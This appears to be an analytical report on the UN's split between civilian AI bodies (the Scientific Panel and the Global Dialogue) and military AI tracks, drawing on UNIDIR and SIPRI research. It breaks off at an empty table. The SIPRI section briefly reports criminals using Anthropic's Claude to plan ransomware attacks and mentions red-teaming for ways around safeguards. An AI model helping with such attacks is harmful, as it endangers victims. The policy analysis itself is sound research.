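# Military AI and the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel: how UNIDIR, SIPRI and other institutes assess the gap

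## How the UN came to handle civilian and military AI separately

The United Nations handles civilian and military artificial intelligence (AI) separately. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a recurring meeting of governments and other interested groups. A clause in the resolution excludes military AI from their work. Military AI falls mainly to the Assembly's First Committee, which prepares resolutions on disarmament and international security, and to an older group of government experts on autonomous weapons.

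Critics argue that this non-military limit leaves a military gap, meaning that military AI lacks an adequate UN forum, evidence base or set of rules. Another reading is that the UN has divided the work among its bodies. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the limits of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue with those of the UN as a whole. The text clearly gives neither of them a mandate for military AI, but that does not mean no UN body addresses the subject. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on it since 2024.

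The terms "civilian" and "military" do not clearly separate AI systems. States define the military domain differently, and some include policing and border control. Much AI is also dual-use. For example, a general-purpose language model can summarise contracts for a law firm and intelligence reports for an army. Military AI includes both autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated, and decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander.

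### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly set the rules for both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

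The Panel produces one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs if it sees a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a risk but cannot tell governments what to do about it. Their task is to synthesise and analyse existing research.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups discuss seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. *UN AI Governance*, by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, notes that this reduces the summary's political weight. The one route to a firmer outcome is through a wider review of the UN's digital commitments, for which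 the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may also reconsider the terms of reference of both bodies at that review, so states could revisit the non-military limit then.

Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can make rules. If states lifted the limit that keeps both bodies to civilian AI, military AI would gain a yearly evidence report and a place in a two-day discussion, but no new rules.

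### How the limit entered the text

The UN General Assembly limited the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain" in the first paragraph of the preamble, and added that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". None of the twelve operative paragraphs repeats this limit. The resolution does not define the military domain, mention dual-use AI or provide a procedure for deciding borderline cases.

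The restriction to civilian uses was not there at the start. Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the negotiations, which ran from January to July 2025. In February they circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what states had asked for and contained no such restriction. The first full draft followed in March. Its paragraph on the Panel's task, reproduced in comments by the international business organisation ICC (2025), covered the opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts of AI with no exception for armed forces. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a detailed summary of the 15 May revision, does not mention a limit either.

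The wording then grew in three steps over six weeks:

- On 4 June the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), introduced the phrase "non-military domain", but only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact.
- On 24 June the United Nations' third revision applied it to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".
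- On 17 July the United Nations' fourth revision extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, in what is essentially the final wording.

In *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025, Global Partners Digital warned that the opening of the 4 June draft now limited both bodies to non-military applications and risked excluding many dual-use systems with clear consequences for human rights. Strictly read, that draft left the scope of the new bodies open, since the phrase described the Compact, but later revisions narrowed it. A week after this warning, Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* listed an "explicit clarification" that the resolution did not apply to military uses. The fourth revision was the first to name the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording in the resolution it adopted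 in August.

It is not known who asked for all this. In the letter accompanying the second revision, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they had worked from member states' edits and from bridging proposals, but they named no state. The speeches at the adoption don't identify who asked either. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, about capacity-building and inclusion, and Denmark, for the European Union, praised the Panel's scientific independence. The document does not record either of them mentioning military AI.

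### The limit before 2025

States had already made this distinction in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, the 2024 agreement in which they first decided to set up the Panel and the Dialogue. The Compact commits them to its objectives and actions only "in the non-military domain". The second revision of June 2025 repeated the sentence setting this limit almost word for word.

The Compact's drafts followed a similar path. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists references to the non-military domain among the changes. A contributor to a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, counted four, all about capacity-building, and thought them useful there. The Compact's overall goal was still unrestricted in that draft. The third revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) dropped the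 four references and instead limited the overall goal to the non-military domain, which affected the whole document. The contributor asked whether governments could now set the Compact's principles aside in military matters. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reported that states had clashed over the military use of technology during the talks.

UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265, from March 2024, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and defined these as systems in the non-military domain. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, arguing that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law, that demands for safety apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI, and that no standard exists for telling the two apart, especially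 for dual-use systems.

The separation therefore predates the 2025 resolution, but that resolution changed what it applies to. In 2024 the phrase limited the scope of a set of commitments and a definition. It now restricts what a standing panel of scientists may assess and what an annual meeting may discuss, which is harder to dismiss as a drafting formality.

### The military track

The UN General Assembly first considered military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Before then, states discussed it in smaller forums outside the UN, such as the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began. On 24 December 2024, on the First Committee's recommendation, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on the topic. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout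 the life cycle of military AI. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, covers weapons and also "systems that support military operations", a phrase broad enough to include decision-support software.

The military track excludes civilian AI, just as the civilian track excludes military AI. The draft of resolution 79/239 specifies that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

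In June 2025, while negotiators were tightening the wording of the civilian resolution, the Secretary-General issued a report on military AI that called for a "dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject. The General Assembly responded in December 2025 by adopting resolution 80/58. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution provided for informal exchanges among states, which took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

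On the same day, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that include AI. That resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed it. Nuclear politics explains some of the difference between this vote and the 167 votes for resolution 80/58, but the comparison suggests that the support for 80/58 was for discussion rather than for rules.

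The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW expert group) drafts elements of a possible agreement on these weapons. It works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. In 2025 the group held several readings of its draft, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes long disputes over how to characterise the weapons, including whether to keep the word "lethal".

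### The limit in practice in 2026

The civilian bodies started work in 2026. Resolution 79/325 had passed by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members. The vote was 117 to 2, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Russia and China voted in favour, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

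The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, less than three weeks after states had met there to discuss military AI. The organisers grouped the Dialogue's seven subjects into four themes: opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Peace and security was not among them. Global Partners Digital lists the members of the joint secretariat as the UN's telecommunication agency, its educational and cultural agency, its office for digital technologies and the Secretary-General's executive office. The list does not include the disarmament office.

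Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless spoke of "killer robots" when opening the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 has no provision for ruling a speaker out of order, so speakers can make such remarks without procedural consequences. But the remarks have no further effect within the Dialogue, because the mandate gives the co-chairs no basis for turning them into a theme.

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic and development questions, approved a Russian-sponsored draft on AI governance that again concerns only non-military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN press release, reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи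 ООН* (2026), in the Russian online newspaper Век, reports 42 abstentions but the same votes for and against. The UN's count is safer to rely on.

Russia has backed the Panel's members, opposed resolution 80/58 and sponsored another text on civilian AI. This record is consistent with a preference for keeping the Assembly's AI work civilian, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the limit in 2025, because many states that support the military track also accepted the limit. The United States has voted against both tracks.

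### Three different gaps

"Gap" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The First Committee, the CCW expert group and the June 2026 exchanges have all given states a place in the UN to discuss military AI, so there is no *forum gap* in the literal sense. A critic could still say that these forums are too narrow, too brief or too easily blocked. The expert group covers one class of weapon and any participant can hold up a decision, while the exchanges lasted three days. Neither is an open-ended working group on military AI as a whole, which would be a UN body that every member state could join for discussions or negotiations.

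An *evidence gap* would mean that governments have no shared scientific assessment of military AI. The non-military limit contributes directly to this gap, because it bars the only panel the Assembly has appointed to assess AI from assessing military uses. Resolution 80/58 provided for talks among states, but not for an expert assessment to inform them. It is harder to judge how much governments lose as a result, because the Panel works from existing research and armed forces keep much of what they know about their own systems secret.

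A *dual-use gap* would mean that no body has responsibility for AI that moves between civilian and military hands. Each track excludes the other's subject, and neither has a rule for systems that belong to both. The limit on the Panel's work can be read in two ways. If it excludes *systems* with military uses, the Panel would have to ignore most general-purpose models, as Global Partners Digital feared. If it excludes only military *purposes*, the Panel can study those models freely but must stop at the point where an army adopts one. The final wording supports either reading, since it refers both to a domain and to purposes. The military track partly covers the earlier stages, because resolution 79/239 includes the design, sale and procurement of AI for military use. But if a company trains an image-recognition model for warehouses and an army later adapts it to pick out vehicles, each track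 could examine only its own part of that history, and neither has the task of following the model from one use to the other.

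## UNIDIR: roundtables, regional consultations and a permanent centre

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies the military uses of AI that the Scientific Panel must leave out. It is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva, and depends on voluntary contributions. States do not negotiate there, and governments do not have to act on its findings. Its reports carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and may differ from those of UNIDIR or the UN.

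UNIDIR's researchers can therefore propose a new UN process on military AI, but only member states can set one up. The researchers also need rival governments to keep attending their meetings, and often to keep paying for them, so they have a reason to favour proposals that most states could accept.

### The roundtable and its conferences

In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy. UNIDIR's web page for the roundtable, *RAISE*, lists 26 members, including staff of the Kenyan and Singaporean defence ministries, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a department head at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, an adviser from the Red Cross and two Microsoft directors. Some other members have chosen not to be listed publicly. Taking part does not commit anyone to a position.

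The Bellagio meeting chose six priority themes: knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, life-cycle management of systems, and destabilisation. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) wrote them up for that year's REAIM summit in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. On data practices, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications*, describe an intelligence system whose training data leaves out places where people commonly carry weapons, so it may flag ordinary behaviour there as a threat.

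Two conferences grew out of the roundtable. UNIDIR held the first with Microsoft, again its partner, in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025, two weeks before the deadline for states and others to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI. UNIDIR says nearly 500 people took part. It held the second in Geneva on 18–19 June 2026, straight after the informal exchanges among states there.

Shortly before the second conference, UNIDIR published an account of where the governance debate had stood at the first. Afina and Mannsperger, in *Benchmark I*, compare four national approaches that speakers presented there:

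- **The Netherlands** puts data governance at roughly 80 per cent of the work of getting an AI system running. Its defence ministry is starting with logistics and will move later to autonomous systems and military decision-making.
- **The United Arab Emirates** would rather develop technology jointly with foreign partners than buy it. Its AI strategy puts health care, education and social services first and security second.
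- **Singapore** has placed its principles for military AI within a national AI strategy. It objects to training programmes that cover only risks, because they leave governments unable to judge the technology for themselves.
- **China** sees mistrust between the major powers as the central problem and blames export controls for part of it. It supports tiered regulation of military AI.

Singapore and the Emirates thus plan for civilian and military AI together at home, although the General Assembly discusses them apart.

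Afina and Mannsperger found wide concern about fragmentation in international governance. They list formats that UN talks on military AI could borrow from other fields, including expert groups, open-ended working groups and independent scientific panels, without choosing among them. Speakers disagreed about whether the existing law of armed conflict requires human involvement in decisions to use force. Afina and Mannsperger also stress that human rights law applies to security uses of AI in both peacetime and war, so it still covers systems labelled military.

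### What the regions wanted

UNIDIR gathered governments' views through five regional consultations in 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them to prepare for the third REAIM summit, with France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners. Asia-Pacific states met in Seoul, European and North American states in Geneva, West Asian and Middle Eastern states in Islamabad, African states in Nairobi, and Latin American and Caribbean states in New York. Companies, academics and civil-society groups also took part. Afina attended all five meetings and reports on them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. South Korea and Spain paid for the study.

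Each consultation included a tabletop exercise built on a fictional scenario. Participants ranked the assurances they would want before buying electronic warfare equipment, swarms of uncrewed surveillance vehicles or decision-support systems. They then worked through how to respond when something went wrong.

Afina found that the regions agreed on more than they had in 2024. Participants wanted both practical tools for applying existing principles and more structured contact with industry, since companies' design choices and testing shape what a military system can do. They worried about escalation between nuclear-armed states, dual-use technology and armed groups acquiring AI.

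The regional meetings differed in scope, with the Latin American and Caribbean meeting extending its agenda beyond the armed forces to law enforcement, border security and organised crime, as the region had done in 2024. Governments also differed in expertise, data and infrastructure, which affected the risks they saw and the policies they thought feasible. An earlier UNIDIR project on autonomous weapons, which Afina and Mannsperger cite, had found states divided over whether existing legal rules were enough.

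Many states said at the consultations that they preferred UN forums to outside initiatives for talks between governments. "Many" is imprecise, but the finding deserves some weight because governments that host the REAIM summits, which are held outside the UN, organised the meetings and paid for the study. The finding supports the case for a UN forum on military AI, but it does not show that those states wanted the Global Dialogue to be that forum.

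### Where the military domain begins

The Latin American agenda illustrates that governments have no common definition of the military domain. In some countries soldiers also police, guard borders and deliver medical supplies, while other governments count little beyond defence and combat as military. Persi Paoli and colleagues examined this problem in July 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted the non-military limit.

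Suppose an army watches a land border with cameras. Image-recognition software flags people and vehicles, and soldiers decide whom to stop. State A regards everything its army does as military, so the limit to non-military AI excludes this system from the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. State B treats border control as policing even when its army does it, so it regards the same software as civilian. The Panel could then assess how often the software makes mistakes, and the Dialogue could discuss how those mistakes affect migrants' rights.

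The reverse is true in the Assembly's military track, where only State A's system belongs. If both governments apply their definitions consistently, each system can be discussed somewhere in the UN, but the two are hard to compare in either track, even if their software is identical. A government that wanted to avoid questions could also call its system military in one forum and a policing tool in the other.

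Persi Paoli and colleagues offer a way to sort such cases by dividing military activity into armed conflict, other operations that require force, support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. Border security falls under support for national security. The categories overlap, and an operation can move from one to another as violence rises. State A is right by a simpler test they use elsewhere in the same text, which counts even finance and procurement software as military when armed forces use it.

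They do not think the variety of definitions is an obstacle to governance, and believe flexible frameworks keep more states in the discussion. Flexibility suits a forum meant to include as many states as possible, but it is less suited to a clause meant to exclude a subject, because each government can decide for itself what the clause covers.

### What UNIDIR's researchers ask of states

Persi Paoli and colleagues turned their analysis into a ten-step road map, mostly for national governments. The main international step is a new process under UN auspices, with regular meetings, to cover military AI as a whole. No such process existed when they wrote. They feared that malicious actors could exploit the loopholes between specialist bodies, which each dealt with a narrow subject such as cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

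States could use the new process to agree on core principles and later develop these into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration. The authors also propose confidence-building measures, which let governments see enough of each other's conduct to avoid misreading it. For example, states could announce certain exercises involving AI in advance, or report accidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. Countries with less expertise would receive training alongside these measures. States could still negotiate binding treaties on particular uses, and the authors think a general framework could even help by leaving specialist forums free to concentrate on their own subjects.

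None of the ten steps would have the Assembly extend the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue to military AI. Afina and Persi Paoli come closest in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, while states were still negotiating the resolution, they listed the planned Panel among civilian initiatives that might be adapted for the military domain. This suggests a similar body for military AI, or at least similar methods, rather than a wider remit for the Panel itself. They also questioned the basis for separating civilian from military AI, since most modern technologies are dual-use in practice, even if not by design. A year later, Afina and Mannsperger noted that two Assembly resolutions of 2024 had "purposefully" excluded the military domain, but did not argue there for reversing the exclusion.

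These texts are therefore not evidence that UNIDIR opposes the non-military limit. Its researchers say that military AI needs a broader UN process and that the line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw. Both points are compatible with keeping the Panel and the Dialogue civilian.

The road map suggests that military principles could draw on the Global Digital Compact's language about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although states confined the Compact to non-military uses. This would be possible even if the Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel could not address military AI themselves.

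The Assembly has since moved towards the regular dialogue that the road map recommends, but the talks of June 2026 fell short of it. UNIDIR has meanwhile continued to produce material for governments. Its *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks for lessons in the norms that states developed for cyberspace, and its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) covers security and defence.

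### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026, the last day of those talks, UNIDIR launched a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The Centre brings the institute's AI work together under the headings of knowledge (research), dialogue (meetings) and action (training or guidance). UNIDIR manages it, with an advisory council of experts and a consultative forum.

In *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview UNIDIR published that day, the institute's director, Robin Geiss, said that parallel communities were working on AI governance but did not connect well. Persi Paoli, who heads its security and technology programme, added that many of the most advanced practices in testing, accountability and risk management were emerging outside the security field. One of the Centre's core objectives is to bring those practices into security work.

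The Centre is UNIDIR's most direct response to the separation of civilian and military AI, particularly the dual-use gap. Its subjects include dual-use problems, so its researchers could follow a model from civilian to military use. They would not, however, have a mandate from the Assembly like the Panel's.

Geiss announced further plans at a UN press conference on 20 October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes three:

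- **A forum** for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, due to start on 22 October. The report calls it the first international forum for the key players, although RAISE had brought together a similar mix of people two years earlier. It also describes Geiss as vague about what the forum would do.
- **Voluntary guidelines for industry**, on which UNIDIR planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week.
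- **Work on armed groups**, which Geiss said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations and to manage logistics.

The industry project was older than the announcement suggested. UNIDIR had launched the framework with the UN human rights office at the REAIM summit in February 2026, but in October Geiss still described it as under development. It is meant to give companies a common baseline and show governments what responsible procurement looks like. The armed-groups project deals with a typical dual-use problem. Persi Paoli and colleagues had warned that such groups can repurpose commercial and open-source tools.

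There is little public evidence of what the forum has done since October. On the Centre's web page, UNIDIR invites interested organisations to join the forum but reports no meetings or results. In November, UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on the Centre's first six months, covering progress, activities and ways to take part. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), published the same month, examines AI systems that can act with some independence, a subject Persi Paoli had named as a research priority in June. Six weeks is too short to call the forum a failure, but it has yet to show what it adds to RAISE and the conferences.

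### Advice without authority

UNIDIR is a research institute, so its forum cannot bind states. Geiss said in June that the goal was to improve coordination and strengthen capacity, not to create a single framework. UNIDIR presents the Centre as a complement to official processes that can keep discussion going between them. The road map goes further and calls on states to create their own process.

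The objection would apply equally to the Panel and the Dialogue, but a General Assembly resolution gives them standing. UNIDIR's forum has no comparable standing, so a state can ignore it without breaking a commitment. The forum may narrow the evidence gap, but it cannot replace the intergovernmental process that UNIDIR's researchers say is missing.

### Who pays

Microsoft helped to launch RAISE and helps to fund the programme behind UNIDIR's AI research. It also has two people on the roundtable's public list. In the report on the regional consultations, Afina thanks one of them, Michael Karimian, as a reviewer and calls for closer engagement with industry. UNIDIR's guidelines for industry are voluntary. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether UNIDIR would have put more weight on binding duties if the programme had no company money.

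According to Geiss, all five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have contributed funding to the Centre. Such broad funding makes it harder for any one donor to steer the work, but a centre that needs all five donors has an incentive to avoid conclusions that any of them would reject. Russia and the United States voted against resolution 80/58, which set up the talks among states, but funding a research centre commits them to much less than joining a UN process would.

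UNIDIR addresses possible conflicts of interest mostly through disclosure. It describes itself as autonomous, names its donors in its reports and attributes the views in those reports to the authors. Readers can then see a possible conflict, but these practices do not show how the institute would handle pressure from a donor.

The publications and statements of UNIDIR's staff offer some reassurance about their independence from funders. In a study paid for by two REAIM hosts, Afina recorded that many states preferred UN forums to initiatives like REAIM. Persi Paoli and colleagues raised the unsettled question of corporate liability while Microsoft was supporting their programme. Geiss, the director, named the five nuclear powers as donors at a press conference and warned at the same event that the margin for human judgement was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain".

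## SIPRI: security risks on both sides of the civilian–military line

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), unlike UNIDIR, is outside the UN. Its researchers study how both military and civilian uses of AI affect peace and security, so their work helps show whether where the UN separates the two is sensible.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, chapter 14 of the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, find "a clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI. They mention it in one sentence, while describing the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They don't call the separation a gap or ask states to end it, so the chapter doesn't show that SIPRI opposes limiting the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Their conclusions are about the military discussion, which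 they consider exploratory on everything except autonomous weapons. They think governments would need more expertise, political will and good faith to advance it, and doubt that these will come soon.

Bruun and colleagues also describe the European Commission's October 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI, which made defence one of eleven priority sectors and included plans for command-and-control systems and secure computing. They call this a departure from the EU's habit of governing military and civilian AI separately. But the strategy promotes the use of AI, so it is a precedent more for joint industrial policy than for joint rules.

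### How far the military discussion has come

The Secretary-General received 49 submissions for the 2025 report on military AI, 31 of them from member states. A year earlier, 73 states had submitted views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer, partly from this difference, that states have a stronger capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them.

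In 2025, 31 states submitted views on military AI, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons in 2024. The other 18 submissions came from bodies such as the Red Cross, civil-society groups and companies. Lack of capacity is only one possible reason for the difference between the state figures. The 2025 request was for views on uses other than autonomous weapons, so a government that worried mainly about those weapons had already answered. The time between the Assembly's request and the finished report was also about a month shorter than in 2024, and diplomats were preparing for UN consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, which 96 states attended. A missing submission does not mean a lack of interest, because 167 states voted in December 2025 for more talks on military AI.

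The count thus supports the weaker claim, about developed positions, better than the claim about capacity. The content of the submissions is stronger evidence. States listed eleven priorities for future talks on military AI, including agreement on definitions and terminology. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the CCW expert group's draft.

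The evidence gap matters more if the military discussion is at such an early stage. Governments that have not settled their positions have the most to gain from a shared assessment of military uses, which the Scientific Panel cannot provide.

### Civilian AI as a security problem

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) argues that AI can endanger peace even when its developers have no military purpose. Boulanin and Palayer also wrote the Yearbook chapter. Charles Ovink works for the UN's disarmament office, which ran the project with SIPRI using EU funding.

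SIPRI describes three routes to harm. The first is misuse, the use of a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. For example, criminals used Anthropic's model Claude to plan and carry out parts of ransomware attacks, including choosing which data to steal and how much money to demand. The Chinese company DJI opposes any use of its drones in combat, but fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

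Harm can also be accidental. Chatbots that produce many errors make it harder for people to tell what is true. If a cyberattack then paralysed part of a country, its government might struggle to calm public demands for retaliation against a suspected state.

The third route is structural, because the spread of AI changes the balance of power between states. Publishing a powerful model openly may help weaker armies and armed groups catch up, but restricting access may provoke the states left out. When the United States limited exports of AI chips to China, China responded with measures that included a General Assembly resolution criticising such controls.

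Invited experts rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. For political uses such as deception and surveillance, 14 of 15 chose the highest score. Nine of 15 did so for cyberattacks, but only one of 14 for physical attacks. The group was too small and too selectively chosen to represent expert opinion in general. Still, its members worried most about harms that require neither weapons nor an army, which a forum on military AI could easily miss.

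As a remedy, Boulanin and colleagues propose responsible innovation. Developers would try to identify the possible harms of a system before release, estimate their likelihood and scale, and change the design accordingly. Large AI companies already do some of this in two ways:

- **Benchmarking** tests a model on a fixed set of questions, for instance about biological weapons, written by specialists. It is easy to repeat and compare, but a model may score misleadingly if the questions were in its training data.
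- **Red-teaming** has experts, or another AI system, probe a model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. It goes deeper, but it costs more and depends on the skill of the testers.

Testers can also look for the wrong risks. OpenAI checked its early models for malware and misleading political content, but did not foresee that people would use them to write spam for a dubious medical product.

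Boulanin and colleagues don't think companies will do enough on their own. A company that tests carefully may fall behind one that releases sooner, and small firms told the researchers they lacked the staff for thorough assessments. Governments therefore have to set minimum standards together. Even so, Boulanin and colleagues may expect too much of developers when they say these practices could prevent or reduce most of the risks. DJI's drones were used in the war despite the company's opposition, and no test of a single model will settle a dispute over chip exports.

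The argument weakens the case for dividing UN work by type of user, because developers make many of the important decisions before anyone knows who the users will be. A hospital, a criminal and an army all get the same safeguards, or the same lack of them. Boulanin and colleagues write that the question of how civilian AI could become a weapon "falls between institutional chairs" in the UN. They show that the talks on the Global Digital Compact largely left it out because military uses were out of scope, while the CCW and REAIM meetings kept to military development.

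They want the Scientific Panel to revisit regularly how AI affects peace and security between states. This goes further than the Yearbook chapter but does not require states to lift the non-military limit. A panel confined to civilian AI can still study whether a chatbot helps criminals break into a power grid. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models similarly addresses security risks without regulating armies. As Bruun and colleagues explain, it directs developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks by default: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

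The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, also already works across the civilian–military line. In *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, it describes its joint programme with SIPRI for civilian AI developers, who it says are too often unaware of how others could misuse their work. The programme trains people but doesn't give governments a place to negotiate.

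### Where military AI lacks rules of its own

SIPRI's researchers have also looked for missing rules on the military side, and have found them in targeting software, nuclear forces and procurement.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide an attack into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon system operates only in the third phase. A decision-support system can contribute to all four, although its use for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

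Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas a person has to believe and act on a decision-support system's mistake before it causes harm. This safeguard is limited because people tend to trust automated advice over their own judgement, and a hurried operator may approve whatever the software recommends. States bound by the relevant treaty must review new weapons for legality, but it is unclear how far this duty extends to software that only advises.

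Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating decision-support systems. They set out three options: add the systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or cover them within general discussions of military AI. They did not choose among these, but recommended that states consider whether a dedicated process was needed, draw on lessons from the weapons talks and commission research. States could discuss these systems at the informal exchanges of June 2026, but the exchanges did not create a dedicated process for them.

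*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) found no framework devoted to AI in nuclear forces. Governments had concentrated on one promise, to keep a human in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made it in 2022. The United States put it into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then took it out after consulting allies. The promise returned in the final document of the 2024 REAIM summit. China did not endorse that document, but the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the principle that November.

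Su and colleagues think this promise covers too little. A president may keep the final decision and still depend on AI that sorts the warning data. And if AI helps one state find another's mobile missile launchers and strike them with conventional weapons, the second state may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Su and colleagues suggest that states specify how much human control they require and set red lines for how far, and for which functions, AI may be used in nuclear and related systems.

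Their paper dates from March 2025, before the Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command that December. With that resolution, states addressed the subject directly, but the three governments that made the 2022 promise all voted against it. The resolution also focuses on human control, so the case for more precise limits remains. SIPRI published further papers on nuclear forces in 2025, in June on the risk of escalation and in October on pragmatic approaches to governance.

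For procurement, by contrast, principles exist and the difficulty is in applying them. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that a defence ministry has the most influence over a system before it signs the contract. At that stage it can ask whether it needs AI at all, demand proof of the supplier's claims and settle who is accountable for failures. But armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. The American F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011, a pace poorly suited to software.

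Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their commitments on responsible AI into their purchasing procedures and publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. They also recommend that states discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, so that each ministry does not have to work everything out alone. They could not readily establish how states apply their commitments when they buy AI, which is itself a reason to ask for published standards. The defence ministries of Canada and the Netherlands funded the study, and its recommendations leave enforcement largely to ministries like them.

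The subject has since reached at least the margins of UN meetings. SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented the study at a side event of the CCW expert group in March 2026. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* builds on remarks at the June exchanges and gives governments five questions to ask before signing a military AI contract.

### One model, four steps

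Suppose a company builds a general-purpose language model and tests it for dangerous abilities. A defence ministry then buys the model and builds it into a tool that recommends targets. The table shows how the UN mandates apply to each step.

| Step | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Assembly's military AI track | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
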